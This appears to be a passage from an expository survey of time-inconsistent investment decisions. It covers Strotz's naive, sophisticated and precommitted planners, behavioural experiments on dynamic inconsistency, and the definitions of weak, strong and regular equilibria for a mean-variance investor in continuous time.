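Foresight doesn't always help, either. He and Zhou cite a 1999 paper by Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin about people who overvalue immediate rewards and must decide when to collect one. A sophisticated person expects that she will be too impatient to wait later, so she sees little point in waiting now and collects early. A naive person wrongly believes she will hold out, so she waits longer and can do better by her own long-run preferences.

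An investor who replans continuously follows each plan only for an instant. Her actual strategy is made of the first moments of many plans, and she may never have wanted it at any date. Sebastian Ebert and Philipp Strack found an extreme case in 2015 for gamblers who follow cumulative prospect theory, Tversky and Kahneman's combination of probability weighting with a value function that measures gains and losses from a reference point. Under Ebert and Strack's assumptions, the gambler would always rather continue, with a plan to quit after either a small loss or a large, unlikely gain, than stop immediately. When the small loss arrives, she prefers a new plan of the same kind to stopping, so she never stops.

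Huang, Nguyen-Huu and Zhou (2019), in *General Stopping Behaviors of Naïve and Non-Committed Sophisticated Agents*, point out that Ebert and Strack themselves regarded this prediction as unrealistic. In Huang, Nguyen-Huu and Zhou's model, a rank-dependent agent decides when to stop a process that moves like a stock price. A naive agent may start and later stop at a threshold, depending on the price process and the weighting function. Naive behaviour therefore does not necessarily lead to ruin, though nothing in the naive investor's method prevents it.

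### Keeping to the first plan

Judged by today's preferences, the best response is to commit to today's best plan. Strotz took his epigraph from the passage in the *Odyssey* where Odysseus asks to be tied to the mast, and he gave everyday examples of commitment devices. Americans saved in Christmas clubs that paid poor interest, and Strotz had his own university salary spread over twelve months instead of nine, although this meant giving up interest.

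He asked why people don't commit themselves more often. His answer was that they are uncertain about their future tastes and opportunities, so they are willing to give something up to keep the freedom to choose later. The running example doesn't have this uncertainty, because the investor knows the drift and the volatility and her preferences never change. An actual investor may learn that the drift is lower than she thought, or need the money early, and a binding plan would then hurt her.

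A second obstacle is specific to financial markets. The investor could try to commit herself by buying a bank contract that pays exactly what her best plan would have paid in year ten. But if she can replicate any payoff by trading, she can also trade away the contract's risk. The contract therefore binds her only if she also gives up her access to the market.

One can also ask why the first self should have authority over the others. Strotz wrote that "the individual over time is an infinity of individuals", and concluded that the usual principle of respecting a person's choices has no clear meaning here, because it does not specify which of her choices to respect.

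The philosopher Edward McClennen argued in the 1980s that the investor does not need a device. His resolute chooser adopts the plan that is best at the outset and carries it out, even though she would choose differently if she faced the later decision without a plan. At the gate, she refuses the 800, gambles if the gate opens, and gets the same 868 as the precommitted investor without paying for a lock. The sophisticated investor, who has the same preferences and opportunities, gets only 800. This comparison is the strongest part of McClennen's argument, since it is odd to call a person rational for foreseeing a loss that she could avoid by doing what she intended.

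The objection to resolute choice is that, when the gate opens, the chooser must give up 730 by her present standards for a plan whose advantages are already in the past. If her preferences at that moment are the ones g describes, it is hard to see why she would do so. If a commitment to personal rules leads her to do it, then g leaves out something she cares about, and resolute choice amounts to a change in the preference.

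### Planning around later selves

Strotz's remaining proposal, which he called consistent planning, was to treat the planner's future departures from a plan as a constraint, like the budget. She rejects any plan she will not follow and picks the best of the rest. Strotz compared her to the eldest of several brothers, who divides the yearly income of an estate among them and gives each brother's interests a different weight. Each year the eldest dies and the next takes over, with weights of his own. The head of the family sets up an irrevocable trust if he can. Otherwise he favours the brothers he likes best now, because he knows that his successor will not favour them.

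Strotz worked out the plan for someone who spends a fixed stock of wealth over time and discounts later satisfaction at a rate that varies with the delay. He concluded that she should behave like someone with a constant discount rate, equal to the rate she applies to the next moment. His calculation let the person at each moment rearrange spending within a short interval but held the total for that interval fixed, so she could not choose how much to leave to her later selves. In 1968 Robert Pollak took up the problem by dividing time into short periods, working backward from the last one, and then letting the periods shrink. In each period the planner chooses her spending knowing how much her later selves would spend out of any wealth she left them. Pollak also found that with logarithmic utility, a naive consumer spends exactly the same amounts as a sophisticated one, who foresees her later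 choices.

Working backward can fail because a later self's best choice may jump when her wealth changes slightly, which can leave the earlier self with no best choice. In 1973, Bezalel Peleg and Menahem Yaari responded by treating each period's self as a separate player and looking for a Nash equilibrium, in which no player gains by deviating alone. This requirement is weaker than Strotz's, which was to find the best plan among those the investor would follow. According to Lotito, Edi Karni and Zvi Safra extended sophisticated choice to gambles and nonexpected utility in the late 1980s.

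Huang and colleagues describe how a naive person could reason her way to an equilibrium when her only decision is when to stop. She starts from the naive rule and asks, for every state, whether stopping now would be better than continuing, given that her later selves will follow that rule. Her answers form a new rule, and she repeats the process with each new rule until it no longer changes. Sometimes one round is enough.

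Strategic reasoning of this kind can lead her to reject a good plan. In a 2017 paper, Ebert and Strack considered a gambler who strongly overweights small probabilities of large losses and plans to stop at either a lower or an upper threshold. Near the upper threshold, the rest of the plan offers a likely small gain against an unlikely large loss. She dislikes this kind of risk, so she will stop before reaching the threshold. The same is true of every upper threshold, so she never starts. Never starting is each self's best reply to the others, yet her first self may strongly prefer a plan that she cannot trust her later selves to finish.

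### Changing the preference

Machina's investor, who takes past risks into account, gambles at the open gate as she had planned. According to He and Zhou, one can always find later preferences that make an investor carry out her original plan. Without further restrictions, the approach therefore predicts only what a precommitted investor would do. It becomes informative when the later preferences must be of the same type as the first.

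He, Strub and Zariphopoulou, in *Forward Rank-Dependent Performance Criteria*, worked out what this requires for rank-dependent utility. They let both the utility function and the weighting function change with time and asked when one strategy stays optimal throughout. If the investor holds any stock at all, her weighting function must have the form

w(p) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + (c − 1) θ √h),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, h is the number of years left, θ is the market price of risk, and c is a positive constant that the investor chooses. Values of c below 1 make her pessimistic and values above 1 optimistic. With c = 0.5 in the running example, an even chance of doing better has a weight of 0.26 at the start, 0.33 after five years and 0.42 with a year to go. The distortion has to fade as the horizon approaches. Her strategy is then the Merton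 strategy for a market in which θ is half as large, so if her relative risk aversion is 2, she keeps half her wealth in the stock instead of all of it. The only other consistent weightings are so pessimistic that she never buys stock.

He and colleagues also considered an investor who starts with a given rank-dependent preference for wealth at a fixed date. They showed that she can stay consistent by adjusting that preference later only if her initial weighting function belongs to this family, which Shaun Wang had introduced for pricing insurance. Every function in the family is either convex throughout or concave throughout. The Tversky–Kahneman function is concave and then convex, so the investor at the gate cannot stay consistent by adjusting her preferences if they must remain rank-dependent.

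A weighting function that contains θ is strange because it makes the investor's attitude to a coin toss depend on the stock's drift. If the drift were 4% instead of 8%, the investor with c = 0.5 would give an even chance a weight of 0.38 at the start instead of 0.26. He and colleagues consider this an advantage, because the preferences then follow the market in real time. That is reasonable if the weighting is a rule for managing money, but less so if it is meant to describe how a person perceives probabilities. According to He and Zhou, there is little experimental or empirical work on how people update their preferences. They also report that mean-variance preferences become time-consistent if the investor adjusts the trade-off between mean and variance appropriately over time.

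Segal's alternative keeps the preference fixed but drops reduction. The investor replaces each later gamble with its certainty equivalent and then values the earlier stage as if it paid that amount. The gamble's certainty equivalent at the gate is 2,270. A 25% chance of 2,270 is worth 558, whereas a 25% chance of 3,000 is worth 737, so she plans to take the 3,000 and follows that plan.

The price of this consistency is that the same 20% chance of 4,000 is worth 868 if the uncertainty resolves at once and 558 if it resolves in two stages. With continuous trading the effect becomes drastic. Take linear utility and the Tversky–Kahneman weighting, and suppose the investor values her position at the end of every period of h years. Treat the stock's return over one period as 0.08h plus or minus 0.2√h, with equal probability. For each unit of money in the stock, the period is worth

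0.08h − 0.159 × 0.2√h,

because she gives the better outcome a weight of only 0.42. This is negative whenever h is below about 0.16 years, or eight weeks. An investor who evaluates her wealth more often than that holds no stock, and in the continuous limit no realistic drift would persuade her to. Under expected utility, by contrast, the number of stages makes no difference.

The remaining option is McKean–Vlasov control, in which the strategy also depends on the whole distribution of wealth as seen from the start. Liang and Yuan doubt that an investor would know this distribution. If she forgets it and treats her present wealth as a new starting point each time, she is the naive investor again. If she keeps track of it, she carries out the plan that was best at time 0, and so needs the same resolve as a resolute chooser.

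### Description or advice

Hu and colleagues read Strotz's three types as a description of what people do when their plans fail, and Huang and colleagues also see time-inconsistent models in general as descriptive. In their view, a classical model can be used to advise an investor because it has an optimal strategy, whereas a time-inconsistent model has no strategy that is best at all dates. He and Zhou add that no common standard exists for ranking the types.

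Strotz's paper supports this reading only in part. It sets out to explain spendthrifts, savings clubs and thrift, but it also makes a recommendation. Strotz wrote that rational behaviour requires a person to take into account the prospect of conflict with herself. He thought most people learn to do so in childhood, when their parents teach them to save.

Those who defend equilibrium as advice address it to an investor who cannot commit. The precommitted plan is not an option for her. If advised to follow it, she would start it and later abandon it, as the naive investor does. She needs to know what to do now, given that her later selves will act on their own preferences. He and Zhou accordingly call the equilibrium strategy a rational choice when commitment is unavailable or doesn't help.

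This reply seems right about a single self, but the best choice now depends on what the later selves will do. If the investor expects them to be naive, she does best by responding to naive behaviour, and the equilibrium strategy may be the wrong response. There may also be several equilibria, some of them poor. In one version of the stopping problem in continuous time, stopping immediately is always an equilibrium, however attractive it would be to continue, because refusing to stop now changes nothing if all later selves will stop at once. Strotz's planner would look for the best plan among those she would follow, whereas the advice to play an equilibrium allows her to follow a bad one.

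### How people choose over time

Experiments can test the theory of sophisticated choice as a description of behavior. The gate comes from a problem that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, with hypothetical payoffs. They asked 141 people to choose between a sure 3,000 and an 80% chance of 4,000 before learning whether they would reach the second stage, and 78% chose the sure 3,000. A direct choice between a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000 has the same overall probabilities, but 65% of the 95 people given that choice preferred the chance of 4,000.

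People in the first group evidently ignored the gate. They committed in advance to the option that most people prefer once the gate is open. In a separate question, 80% preferred a sure 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000. The first group's behaviour fits Segal's stage-by-stage evaluation better than it fits the investor in the table, who reduces the two stages to one and plans to gamble. The result cannot show whether people are sophisticated, because the subjects could not change their minds later.

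Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden (1998), in *Dynamic Choice and the Common Ratio Effect*, reached a different conclusion in an experiment with real money. They broke the step from a two-stage problem to a single-stage one into four principles, and gave different versions of the problem to different subjects. The experiment rejected timing independence, which requires a person to make the same choice whether she chooses before or after an earlier risk has resolved. It did not reject reduction or separability, the principle that past risks do not matter. Dynamic inconsistency predicts this pattern, which counts against Segal and Machina. The two experiments may disagree partly because of the probabilities involved. *When Allais meets Ulysses* reports that in a later experiment, where each subject faced all the versions, the level of the probabilities played an important role in whether people violated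 reduction.

Evidence that people are inconsistent doesn't show how they respond to their inconsistency. The choice at the gate doesn't distinguish a naive person from a sophisticated one, since both take the 3,000. But the naive person would pay up to 868 for the ticket, and the sophisticated one only up to 737. Hey and Lotito (2007), in *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, therefore observed both their subjects' decisions and the values the subjects put on the decision problems. Most subjects were naive or resolute, with slightly more naive than resolute, and very few were sophisticated.

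Georgalos (2016) found nearly the opposite in a portfolio experiment where subjects did not know the probabilities. Among those whose choices were sensitive to this uncertainty, most were sophisticated and only a few were naive or resolute. An investment task may encourage people to think ahead more than an abstract decision tree does, but this is only a guess because the experiments differ in many other ways.

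*Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice* (Heimer, Iliewa and colleagues, 2023), the largest study, combines experiments with the records of an online broker. The broker had 187,521 customers in more than 150 countries, who mostly made leveraged bets on exchange rates between 2013 and 2015. For each position, customers had to set in advance the gain and the loss at which it would close, and could change both limits later. Of these traders, 46% most often set the loss limit closer to the opening price than the gain limit, which means cutting losses and letting gains run. Another 32% most often did the reverse, and the remaining 22% usually kept the two limits equally far away, which was the default.

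The traders then did the opposite of what they had planned. When a position was losing, they most often moved the loss limit further away, and when it was winning, they most often closed it before it reached the gain limit. In the median position, adjusted for leverage, the gain limit was initially 3.9 percentage points further away than the loss limit, but by the time the position closed, the loss limit was 5.5 points further away. The planned distribution of returns had a long right tail, but the actual one had a long left tail.

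These data cannot rule out that traders learned something new, or that they set their limits without much thought because they knew they could change them. The researchers therefore also ran a main experiment with 295 people. One group could accept or refuse a single fair bet of 50 cents, and another could accept up to 26 such bets in a row and stop at any time. A third group faced the same sequence but first set binding gain and loss limits.

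In the third group, 94 of 99 people accepted the first bet, and 84% of them had set a tighter limit on losses than on gains. In the second group, without limits, people were over 20 percentage points more likely to continue after losing the first bet than after winning it. They were also about 13 points less likely than the third group to accept the first bet. Heimer and colleagues take this last difference as evidence that some people foresee their inconsistency, because someone who expected to keep to her plan would gain nothing from a binding limit.

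In another experiment with 149 people, some could override their limits when they reached them. About 81% of those who reached a limit went on betting, yet people were as willing to start under these soft limits as under binding ones. This is partial sophistication at best, because a fully sophisticated person would know that a limit she can override is nearly worthless. Preferring to be bound is evidence of a desire to commit, which Strotz also ascribed to his sophisticated planner, but it doesn't show that people without a commitment device choose equilibrium strategies.

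A further experiment, with 160 people, bears on whether the earlier or the later self should decide. After the first bet, the researchers reworded the decision, asking subjects for the largest total loss and the largest total gain at which they would stop. The subjects returned to cutting losses and letting gains run. Heimer and colleagues conclude that the original plan is the better guide to what people want. Using prospect theory as the measure, they estimate that a sophisticated person would pay up to 1.66 times the stake of one bet to be able to commit, and that a naive person's total losses can reach twice that stake. The argument gives some support to precommitment, but it assumes that rewording a question brings people closer to their real preferences.

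Rank-dependent utility alone does not predict the pattern in these data, in which people stop early after gains and chase losses. Heimer and colleagues derived the predictions of several models and found that explaining the pattern also required a reference point, with risk aversion above it and risk seeking below it. The data are therefore strong evidence that people fail to carry out their plans, but weaker evidence about investors with the mean-variance, rank-dependent and betweenness preferences whose equilibria mathematicians have studied.

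## Equilibrium among an investor's successive selves

In the game between a sophisticated investor and her later selves, each self controls the portfolio only during her own turn and takes what the later selves will do as given. An investor who trades on a few dates can find an equilibrium by working backward from the last date. If she trades continuously, equilibrium must be defined carefully, and several definitions are in use.

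### Two trading dates

Suppose an investor with mean-variance preferences and γ = 0.01 has wealth of 100 and two years left, and can change her portfolio only at the start of each year. To simplify the arithmetic, suppose also that the stock either rises by 28% or falls by 12% each year with equal probability, which gives the same mean return of 8% and standard deviation of 20% as before.

The self who decides at the start of year two knows her wealth. If she holds an amount π in the stock, it adds 0.08π to her expected final wealth and 0.04π² to its variance, so her mean-variance value rises by 0.08π − 0.0002π². She does best to hold 200 whatever her wealth, borrowing if she has less than that. The self at the start of year one knows her successor will hold 200. The gain on that holding is independent of the gain on her own, so it adds the same mean and variance to final wealth however much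 she holds. She faces the same problem as her successor, so she also holds 200.

If she could bind herself, she would choose a different plan. The table compares her with the precommitted and the naive investor.

| Investor | Year one | Year two, after a rise | Year two, after a fall | Value at the outset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precommitted | 232 | 120 | 280 | 117.28 |
| Equilibrium | 200 | 200 | 200 | 116.00 |
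| Naive | 232 | 200 | 200 | 115.80 |

The precommitted investor holds less stock after a rise and more after a fall, which narrows the range of her possible final results and so lowers the variance she sees at the outset. By the start of year two she knows the first year's result, and switching to 200 raises her value by 1.28 whether the stock has risen or fallen. The naive investor starts on the precommitted plan, then switches, and ends up with the lowest value.

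For any finite number of dates, He and Zhou define an equilibrium as a rule û that gives a holding for each date t and wealth x. The holding û(t, x) must be the best choice for the self at t if all later selves follow û. In the example, û is 200 at both dates and every level of wealth.

### Why an instant is too short

With continuous trading, the self at time t would control the portfolio only for an instant. Holding a different amount of stock for an instant does not change the distribution of final wealth, so no self could gain by departing from any strategy. Every strategy, however bad, would then be an equilibrium.

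Ivar Ekeland and Ali Lazrak found a way around this in 2006 for a model of economic growth without randomness, and Tomas Björk and Agatha Murgoci extended it to random processes in 2010. They let the self at time t control the portfolio for a short period, from t to t + ε, and compared her gain with the length of that period. For an investor who cares about the conditional law of final wealth, Liang and colleagues write the condition as

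limsup (as ε → 0) of [g(law of X(T) after deviating on [t, t + ε)) − g(law of X(T) without deviating)] / ε ≤ 0.

Both laws are conditional on what the investor knows at time t, and the inequality must hold for every t and every deviation. The definition uses a limsup because the ratio might oscillate rather than converge as ε shrinks. The limsup is the largest value that the ratio keeps coming arbitrarily close to, and it must not be positive.

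Suppose the mean-variance investor plans to hold no stock until the horizon. If she instead holds 200 for a period of length ε, her value rises by 8ε. This gain vanishes as the period shrinks, but dividing it by ε gives a constant 8 per year, so holding no stock is not an equilibrium. If she plans to hold 200 and deviates to some other constant amount u, her value falls by 0.0002(u − 200)² per year, so no constant deviation raises it.

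A deviation does not have to be constant, since she could also change her holding within the short period. He and Jiang (2021), in *On the Equilibrium Strategies for Time-Inconsistent Problems in Continuous Time*, prove that, under certain smoothness conditions, the first-order gain depends only on how much she holds at the instant the deviation begins. A strategy that passes the test against all constant deviations therefore passes it against all the others they consider. Earlier papers differed in which deviations they allowed, but the theorem shows that their definitions lead to the same equilibria.

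### Whether later selves react

After a deviation, the investor is slightly richer or poorer than she would otherwise have been, so the definition of equilibrium must specify how her later selves respond. Under a feedback strategy, they apply a rule to their actual wealth, so the deviation changes their holdings. Under an open-loop strategy, their holdings depend on the stock's movements but not on her wealth, so the deviation does not change their holdings.

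For the investor who always holds 200, the distinction is irrelevant. It starts to matter when risk aversion depends on wealth. Take the two-year example again, but let γ = 2/x, where x is wealth at the moment of decision, so that a richer investor minds variance less. The self at the start of year two then puts exactly her whole wealth in the stock. What the first self does depends on how she thinks of that choice:

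- If she expects her successor to invest all of whatever wealth she then has, she holds 82. Each unit she gains in year one will also be at risk in year two, and this makes her more cautious.
- If she treats her successor's holdings as two fixed amounts of money, one for each movement of the stock, she holds 93. In both cases the successor really does invest all her wealth, but here the first self assumes that the amounts would stay the same if she deviated.
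- If she treats her successor's decision as a fixed fraction of wealth, she is back at 82, although this strategy is also open-loop.

He and Zhou report the same pattern in continuous time. For this kind of mean-variance investor, the open-loop equilibrium in amounts of money (Hu, Jin and Zhou, 2012) differs from the feedback equilibrium (Björk, Murgoci and Zhou, 2014). The two coincide if the decision variable is instead the fraction of wealth invested.

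One reason He and Zhou prefer feedback strategies is that it is odd for an investor's behaviour to depend on whether her decision is written as money or as a percentage. Another comes from Strotz's consumer, who must spend a fixed budget over several dates. If her later spending is a list of fixed amounts, her current self has to spend exactly what those amounts leave. She has no choice to make, so every plan that uses up the budget is an open-loop equilibrium. If her later selves instead spend fractions of whatever is left, her current self has a real decision.

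Open-loop strategies are easier to analyse, which is why Liang and colleagues use them for general g. If the later amounts of money do not change, a deviation that adds φ to the stock holding between t and t + ε only adds φ times the stock's return over that period to final wealth. If the later fractions do not change, it multiplies final wealth by a factor close to one. In either case they can compute the effect on g without knowing how the strategy would respond to a change in wealth. If a strategy does not depend on wealth, later selves act the same way after a deviation under either definition, so both definitions give the same result.

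### Levels of wealth the investor never reaches

A feedback strategy gives a holding for every level of wealth, including levels the investor will never reach. Theorists of the discrete-time game disagreed about whether the holdings at those levels matter. Pollak required that no self want to depart from the strategy, even if earlier selves had departed from it. Peleg and Yaari required this only when all earlier selves had followed it. He and Jiang side with Peleg and Yaari, arguing that today's self has no reason to care what she would do in circumstances the strategy rules out.

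The choice matters for an investor whose γ is inversely proportional to wealth. In the equilibrium that Björk, Murgoci and Zhou found, the proportion of wealth in the stock depends only on time, so wealth never falls to zero. If wealth were negative, γ would be negative too, and the investor would like variance. Their strategy is not an equilibrium at negative wealth, so it fails the stricter test but passes He and Jiang's. He and Zhou give another example, an investor who maximises the median of her final wealth. Some strategies that are equilibria for her actual starting wealth would not be equilibria if she had started with some other amount.

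The weaker test doesn't check what later selves would do at wealth levels that the strategy itself never reaches. A deviation can carry wealth to such a level, and whether it benefits the current self then depends on those unchecked choices. This problem doesn't arise for the mean-variance investor who holds 200, because the stock's movements can take her wealth to any level, positive or negative, at any time after the start. For her, the two tests are the same.

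### Each scenario or an average

The definition above applies to each scenario separately, since the conditional law at time t depends on what the stock has done. Liang and colleagues call a strategy that satisfies it a Type I equilibrium. For Type II, which Yushi Hamaguchi proposed in 2021, they average the gain per unit of time over scenarios before letting ε shrink. The limsup of this average must not be positive for any bounded, nonnegative weights that depend only on what the investor knows at time t. The condition must hold for almost every t, so it can fail on a set of dates with total length zero.

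Because the weights can single out any group of scenarios, the two definitions usually agree, but they can differ when the gain is concentrated in ever rarer scenarios. For a contrived example, suppose that deviating from a strategy for a time ε gains 1 in a set of scenarios with probability ε and nothing elsewhere, and that this set shrinks to nothing as ε goes to zero. In each scenario the gain is zero once ε is small enough, so the strategy can still be a Type I equilibrium, but the average gain is ε, or 1 per unit of time, so it is not a Type II equilibrium.

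Liang and colleagues consider Type II more suitable when the stock's drift and volatility change at random. The equilibrium condition for the self at time t then depends on the value at s = t of a process Z(t, s), where s runs over times from t onward. The theory that produces this process determines it only up to a set of times of total length zero, and a single moment is such a set, so Z(t, t) has no definite value without further assumptions. When drift and volatility are constant, as in the running example, the equilibrium strategies for the betweenness preferences they study are of Type I.

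### A gain that the definition ignores

The most serious objection to the definition is that it allows some profitable deviations. If a deviation of length ε gains ε², the gain per unit of time is ε, which tends to zero as the deviation gets shorter. The strategy therefore counts as an equilibrium, even though the investor would be better off deviating, however short the period.

This happens in the running example. Suppose the mean-variance investor plans to hold 200, and consider a deviation that starts at 200 and then cuts the holding by k for every unit of money she gains after t (and raises it by k for every unit she loses). When ε is small, her value changes by about

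(0.64k − 0.16k²) ε².

This is positive for every k between 0 and 4, and largest for k = 2. The precommitted investor in the two-year example also sold after gains and bought after losses, and doing so helps here for the same reason. At time t the result of the short period is still uncertain, and the deviation reduces the variance by more than enough to make up for a slightly lower mean. The next table shows the largest possible gain from a deviation of each length.

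| Length of the deviation | Largest gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| One month | 0.0045 | 0.054 |
| One trading day | 0.00001 | 0.003 |

On a wealth of 100, even the gain from deviating for a month is negligible, and a tiny trading cost would outweigh it. The total gain is also negligible when the periods are short. If every self deviated for a period of length ε, the gains from the 1/ε deviations in a year would add up to about 0.64ε, which still tends to zero. This sum is only a rough guide, because each gain is judged by a different self. A first-order gain, such as the 8ε from buying stock, would add up to 8 a year however short the periods. The objection still stands for large sums without trading costs, though, because a player in an equilibrium should have nothing to gain by deviating.

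### Weak, strong and regular equilibria

Huang and Zhou (2018), in *Strong and Weak Equilibria for Time-Inconsistent Stochastic Control in Continuous Time*, call the standard definition weak equilibrium. In a strong equilibrium, any given deviation brings no gain if it lasts a short enough time. Every strong equilibrium is also weak. A weak equilibrium is strong if every deviation has a strictly negative first-order effect, so the difficult cases are those in which some deviation has zero first-order effect.

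They studied an agent who controls the rates at which a system jumps between finitely many states, and whose discounting makes her preferences inconsistent over time. In a two-state example, they constructed a weak equilibrium that the agent would want to leave. They also proved that such systems have strong equilibria if the set of available rates is compact (closed and bounded).

In a discrete-time equilibrium, no self gains by deviating. But Huang and Zhou show that as the periods shrink, discrete-time equilibria can converge to a strategy that is only a weak equilibrium, so defining equilibrium as their limit does not rule out profitable deviations.

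He and Jiang asked whether strong equilibria exist when wealth moves continuously, and expanded the gain from a deviation in powers of ε. A deviation that starts from the same holding as the strategy has no first-order effect, so the second-order term decides. One part of that term is proportional to the difference in how strongly the two strategies react to wealth, and the other to the square of that difference, like the 0.64k and −0.16k² in the example. When the difference is small, the linear part dominates, and the investor can choose the sign of the difference to make that part positive. A strong equilibrium is therefore possible only if the coefficient of the linear part is zero. Close to the horizon, this would require the mean-variance investor to hold no stock, but the first-order condition requires her to hold about 200, so no sufficiently smooth strategy is a strong equilibrium.

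He and Jiang obtained the same result in two other problems, in which the inconsistency comes from discounting. In one, an investor spends part of her wealth over time and invests the rest. In the other, a person with a random income divides it between her own consumption and a bequest. The second-order terms are inconclusive there, so they had to go to the third order. They also say that their analysis of the mean-variance investor carries over to an investor whose γ is inversely proportional to wealth.

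In these results, a self can deviate to a holding that depends on wealth. If she can only switch to a constant holding during the short period, the mean-variance investor's holding of 200 is a strong equilibrium, because any other constant amount u lowers her objective by 0.0002(u − 200)² per year, with no higher-order terms. The strategies known for the other two problems are not strong equilibria even under this restriction.

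| Problem | Known weak equilibrium: regular? | Strong against constant deviations? | Any smooth strategy strong against deviations that react to wealth? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-variance, constant γ | yes | yes | no |
| Spending and investing | yes | not for some common discount functions | no |
| Consumption and bequest | no | no | no |

He and Jiang conclude that strong equilibrium is too strict, and propose regular equilibrium instead. Regular equilibrium also compares values directly, but it considers only deviations whose initial holding differs from the equilibrium holding. It therefore excludes the problematic deviation in the example, which starts from exactly 200. A deviation that starts from 210 and then reacts in the same way loses 0.02 per year to first order, and this loss outweighs its second-order gain if the deviation lasts less than about nine days.

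The new condition excludes the deviations that cause the trouble, but it still rules out some strategies that the standard definition accepts. In the bequest problem, every deviation from the known weak equilibrium has a first-order effect of zero. The standard definition therefore accepts that strategy, even though a zero effect gives the person no reason to prefer it. The regular definition rejects it.

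When strategies may depend on the whole past, Camilo Hernández and Dylan Possamaï call the counterpart of strong equilibrium a strict equilibrium. They suggested that their equations for weak equilibria would also characterise strict ones under an additional condition. He and Jiang reply that this condition does not hold in general, again because deviations from the same starting point have no first-order effect. Hernández and Possamaï also mention intermediate versions that replace ε by another function of the length, such as ε². The mean-variance investor's 200 is not an equilibrium under the ε² version either, because her possible gain is a multiple of ε².

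Wang (2025), in *Closed-loop strong equilibria for time-inconsistent control problems with higher-order moments*, considered an investor who also cares about the skewness and kurtosis of final wealth, which measure its asymmetry and the weight of its tails. With constant market coefficients, the known weak equilibrium for this investor is not always strong, even against constant deviations.

### One length for all deviations

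Even in a strong equilibrium, how short a deviation must be before it stops benefiting the investor may depend on the deviation. Wang points out that a stricter definition would use a single threshold for all deviations, as a discrete-time model does when it fixes its trading dates in advance, but that the usual sufficient conditions cannot guarantee that one exists.

Possamaï and Rodriguez Polo (2026), in *Here, there and everywhere*, call a strategy an equilibrium if, for every tolerance δ > 0, there is a single length such that no shorter deviation, at any date, gains more than δ times its own duration, except in circumstances with probability zero. They show that such a strategy also satisfies the standard first-order definition. The mean-variance investor's 200 would meet this requirement, because the most she can gain from a deviation of length ε is about 0.64ε² at every date. With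 a tolerance of 0.01 per year, for example, no deviation shorter than about five and a half days exceeds the limit.

Their theorems do not cover the mean-variance investor, however, because her objective is not an expected payoff. They study an agent who maximises an expected payoff that depends on the current state, such as an investor who measures final wealth against her current wealth, a reference point that changes over time. For such agents they prove a dynamic programming principle, an equation that links the equilibrium values at successive dates. Possamaï and Rodriguez Polo also assume that the agent influences only the drift of the process, whereas an investor who buys more stock raises both the drift and the volatility of her wealth.

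Most results on whether equilibria exist, including the continuous-time proofs that He and Zhou review, also assume that the agent does not control the volatility. The usual proof starts from a guess about what later selves will do, computes the current self's best response, and looks for a guess that matches that response. *Equilibrium under Time-Inconsistency* (2026) instead adds a reward for randomising actions and lets that reward shrink to zero, but it too concerns control of the drift. Investors who choose how much stock to hold do control the volatility of their wealth, so for them researchers have mostly derived a candidate strategy for each preference separately and then checked that it is an equilibrium.

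## The first-order condition for an equilibrium

A short deviation changes the conditional distribution of final wealth only slightly, so a self's gain from it depends on how g responds to small changes in a distribution. That response has a simple formula for each of the preferences described so far. Substituting the formula into the definition of equilibrium gives an equation that the strategy must satisfy at every date, and researchers derive candidate strategies from this equation.

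### Mixing a little of one law into another

The probabilities in a distribution must always add up to one, so it is impossible to raise one of them and leave the rest alone. The natural small change is to mix in a little of another distribution. Start with a law P and replace it, with a small probability s, by a law Q. The result is (1 − s)P + sQ. The preference is differentiable at P if there is a function U(x; P) of the outcome x such that, for every Q,

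g((1 − s)P + sQ) = g(P) + s {E_Q[U(X; P)] − E_P[U(X; P)]} + terms that vanish faster than s,

where E_Q and E_P are averages under the two laws. An expected-utility investor whose utility function happened to be U(x; P) would compare Q with P by exactly the difference in the curly brackets.

For mean-variance preferences the formula follows from multiplying out. Apart from the term (γ/2)(E[X])², the functional is already linear in probabilities. When the mean moves from m to m + δ, its square rises by 2mδ plus the much smaller δ². Hence

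U(x; P) = x − (γ/2)x² + γmx,

where m is the mean of P. Take γ = 0.01 and let P be the even gamble between 50 and 150. The function is then 2x − 0.005x², which averages 137.5 over the gamble and equals 200 at an outcome of 200. Mixing in a sure 200 with probability 1% should therefore raise g by about 0.01 × 62.5 = 0.625, and the exact increase is 0.630. For a 50% mixture the same calculation predicts 31.25, whereas the true increase is 43.75, so the formula is reliable only for small changes.

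This idea comes from *Expected Utility Analysis without the Independence Axiom* (Machina, 1982), which shows that the basic tools of expected utility analysis need only smooth preferences, not the independence axiom. *Generalized Expected Utility Analysis and the Nature of Observed Violations* (Machina, 1985) calls U(x; P) the local utility function at P. An investor with smooth preferences respects stochastic dominance exactly when all her local utility functions are increasing, and she dislikes every mean-preserving spread exactly when they are all concave. These results hold for large changes as well as small ones, because a large change is the sum of small changes along the path of mixtures from one law to another.

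The mean-variance function is concave but not increasing everywhere. Its slope, 1 − γ(x − m), is negative for outcomes more than 1/γ above the mean, the limit found earlier.

Adding a constant to U(x; P) does not affect the formula, which uses only the difference between two averages. The kind of smoothness assumed matters more. Machina (2000), in *Payoff Kinks in Preferences Over Lotteries*, explains that the early work assumed Fréchet differentiability, which requires the linear approximation to be accurate for all nearby distributions at once. Rank-dependent utility does not satisfy this requirement, but Chew, Karni and Safra (1987) showed that most of the results hold under weaker assumptions. Liang and colleagues need only a derivative along each straight line of mixtures, at almost every point of the line. Their definition therefore covers rank-dependent utility and preferences defined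 only implicitly by an equation.

### The local utility functions of the main families

Betweenness preferences show how differentiation works when g has no explicit formula. The value g of the mixture solves

(1 − s) E_P[F(X/g)] + s E_Q[F(X/g)] = 0.

As s rises from zero, g must change to keep the left side at zero. Differentiating with respect to s gives the rate of change

{E_Q[F(X/g)] − E_P[F(X/g)]} × g² / E_P[X F′(X/g)].

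The local utility function is therefore F(x/g) times a positive number that does not depend on x. Under rank-dependent utility, mixing changes the probability that final wealth exceeds x in proportion to s, and the decision weight changes with that probability at the rate w′. The table gives the marginal local utility U′(x; P), which is the slope of the local utility function, because the first-order condition uses only the slope.

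| Preference | Marginal local utility at x | What it depends on besides x |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | U′(x) | nothing |
| Mean-variance | 1 − γ(x − m) | the mean m |
| Rank-dependent | u′(x) w′(p) | the chance p of more than x |
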